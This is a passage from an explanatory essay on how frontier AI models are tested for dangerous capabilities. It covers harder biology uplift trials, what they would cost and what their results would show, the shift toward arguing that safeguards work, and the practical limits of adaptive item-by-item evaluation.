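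Deciding how much help is too much can also be hard. A model might be very useful to trained scientists without enabling them to create a new kind of weapon, and a single test score is unlikely to show the point at which its help becomes enough to do so. The Frontier Model Forum counts this decision among the hardest parts of a bottleneck assessment. It suggests adding expert judgement, with a safety margin, when direct evidence is limited.

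Once a developer can no longer rule out a capability, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes this change and quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The tests then have to measure how well the safeguards work, and harder capability items help little with that.

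### Whether the tests should be harder

In the blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) argues that a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring, but a high score often fails to convince people that the danger is real. He cites a biology test on which leading models did as well as doctoral students. Critics could reply that answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory. In a later test, models had to work out why an experiment had gone wrong, and they did much worse than experts. But if the next model passes that test, critics could still say that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask it.

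When a model passes a test, developers respond with a slightly harder one. Righetti worries that a dangerous model could arrive before anyone has built a test hard enough that passing it would justify costly measures, such as locking down the model's weights or pausing development. He recommends first agreeing on a result that would be convincing, then designing the test to look for it.

His example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each participant gets $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. Half of them have help from an AI model, and the others have only the internet.

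Such a trial would be expensive mainly because successes would probably be rare. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. The trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the participants' budgets alone would come to $14 million. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically instead of for every model, then applying the results to similar models.

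Even this trial's results could be disputed, because giving people a laboratory and a clear goal removes obstacles that real attackers face. If both groups often succeeded, the results would show that the model makes little difference, but also that the danger already exists without it.

Righetti is right that someone has to build the hardest tests early, because they take years to design and will be needed as soon as a model passes all the others. But the calculations by Bova and colleagues are a reason to keep the easier tests too, because a developer with only the hardest test would get little warning before its models began to pass it.

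### Why nobody seems to test item by item

No published dangerous-capability suite appears to choose its items one at a time from a calibrated bank, with a harder item after a success and an easier one after a failure. The nearest example is Spagliardi and colleagues' replay on WMDP's biology questions, which ranked models by their answers but didn't test them against a danger threshold. Gekker and colleagues mention that a suite could adapt its items to a model's performance. They think this could provide more information but warn that it might make the suite inconsistent or unreliable.

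The most obvious obstacle is that there are hardly any items to choose from. AISI has two cyber ranges and six tasks of eight hours or more. Calibration is also difficult, because few models can do the hardest tasks. By May 2026, AISI had reported complete attacks on The Last Ones from only two models. Before the first of them succeeded, every model had failed, so the task would have had no finite difficulty estimate.

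Adaptive selection also picks the wrong items. It favours those the model has about an even chance of passing, but a tester worried about a 10% or 1% success rate has to run the most dangerous tasks many times, even though the model will fail most of the runs. Skipping these tasks after a few failures on easier ones would save money by cutting the runs that the decision depends on.

Accountability is a weaker objection to adaptive testing. METR wanted a protocol that a developer could specify in advance and an outsider could check, which is easiest if every model gets the same tasks. But a developer using an adaptive test can still publish its rule for choosing items beforehand, and afterward a log of every item the model received.

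Adaptive testing would fit best in the cheapest stage, the automated benchmarks, which have hundreds or thousands of questions that many earlier models have answered. A tester could use the sequential probability ratio test with a deliberately low cut-off and stop after a few questions if a model was far below it. This would save little time, because the benchmarks take only days. Most of the time and money goes into the agent tasks, expert work and human trials, which have too few items for an adaptive program to choose from.
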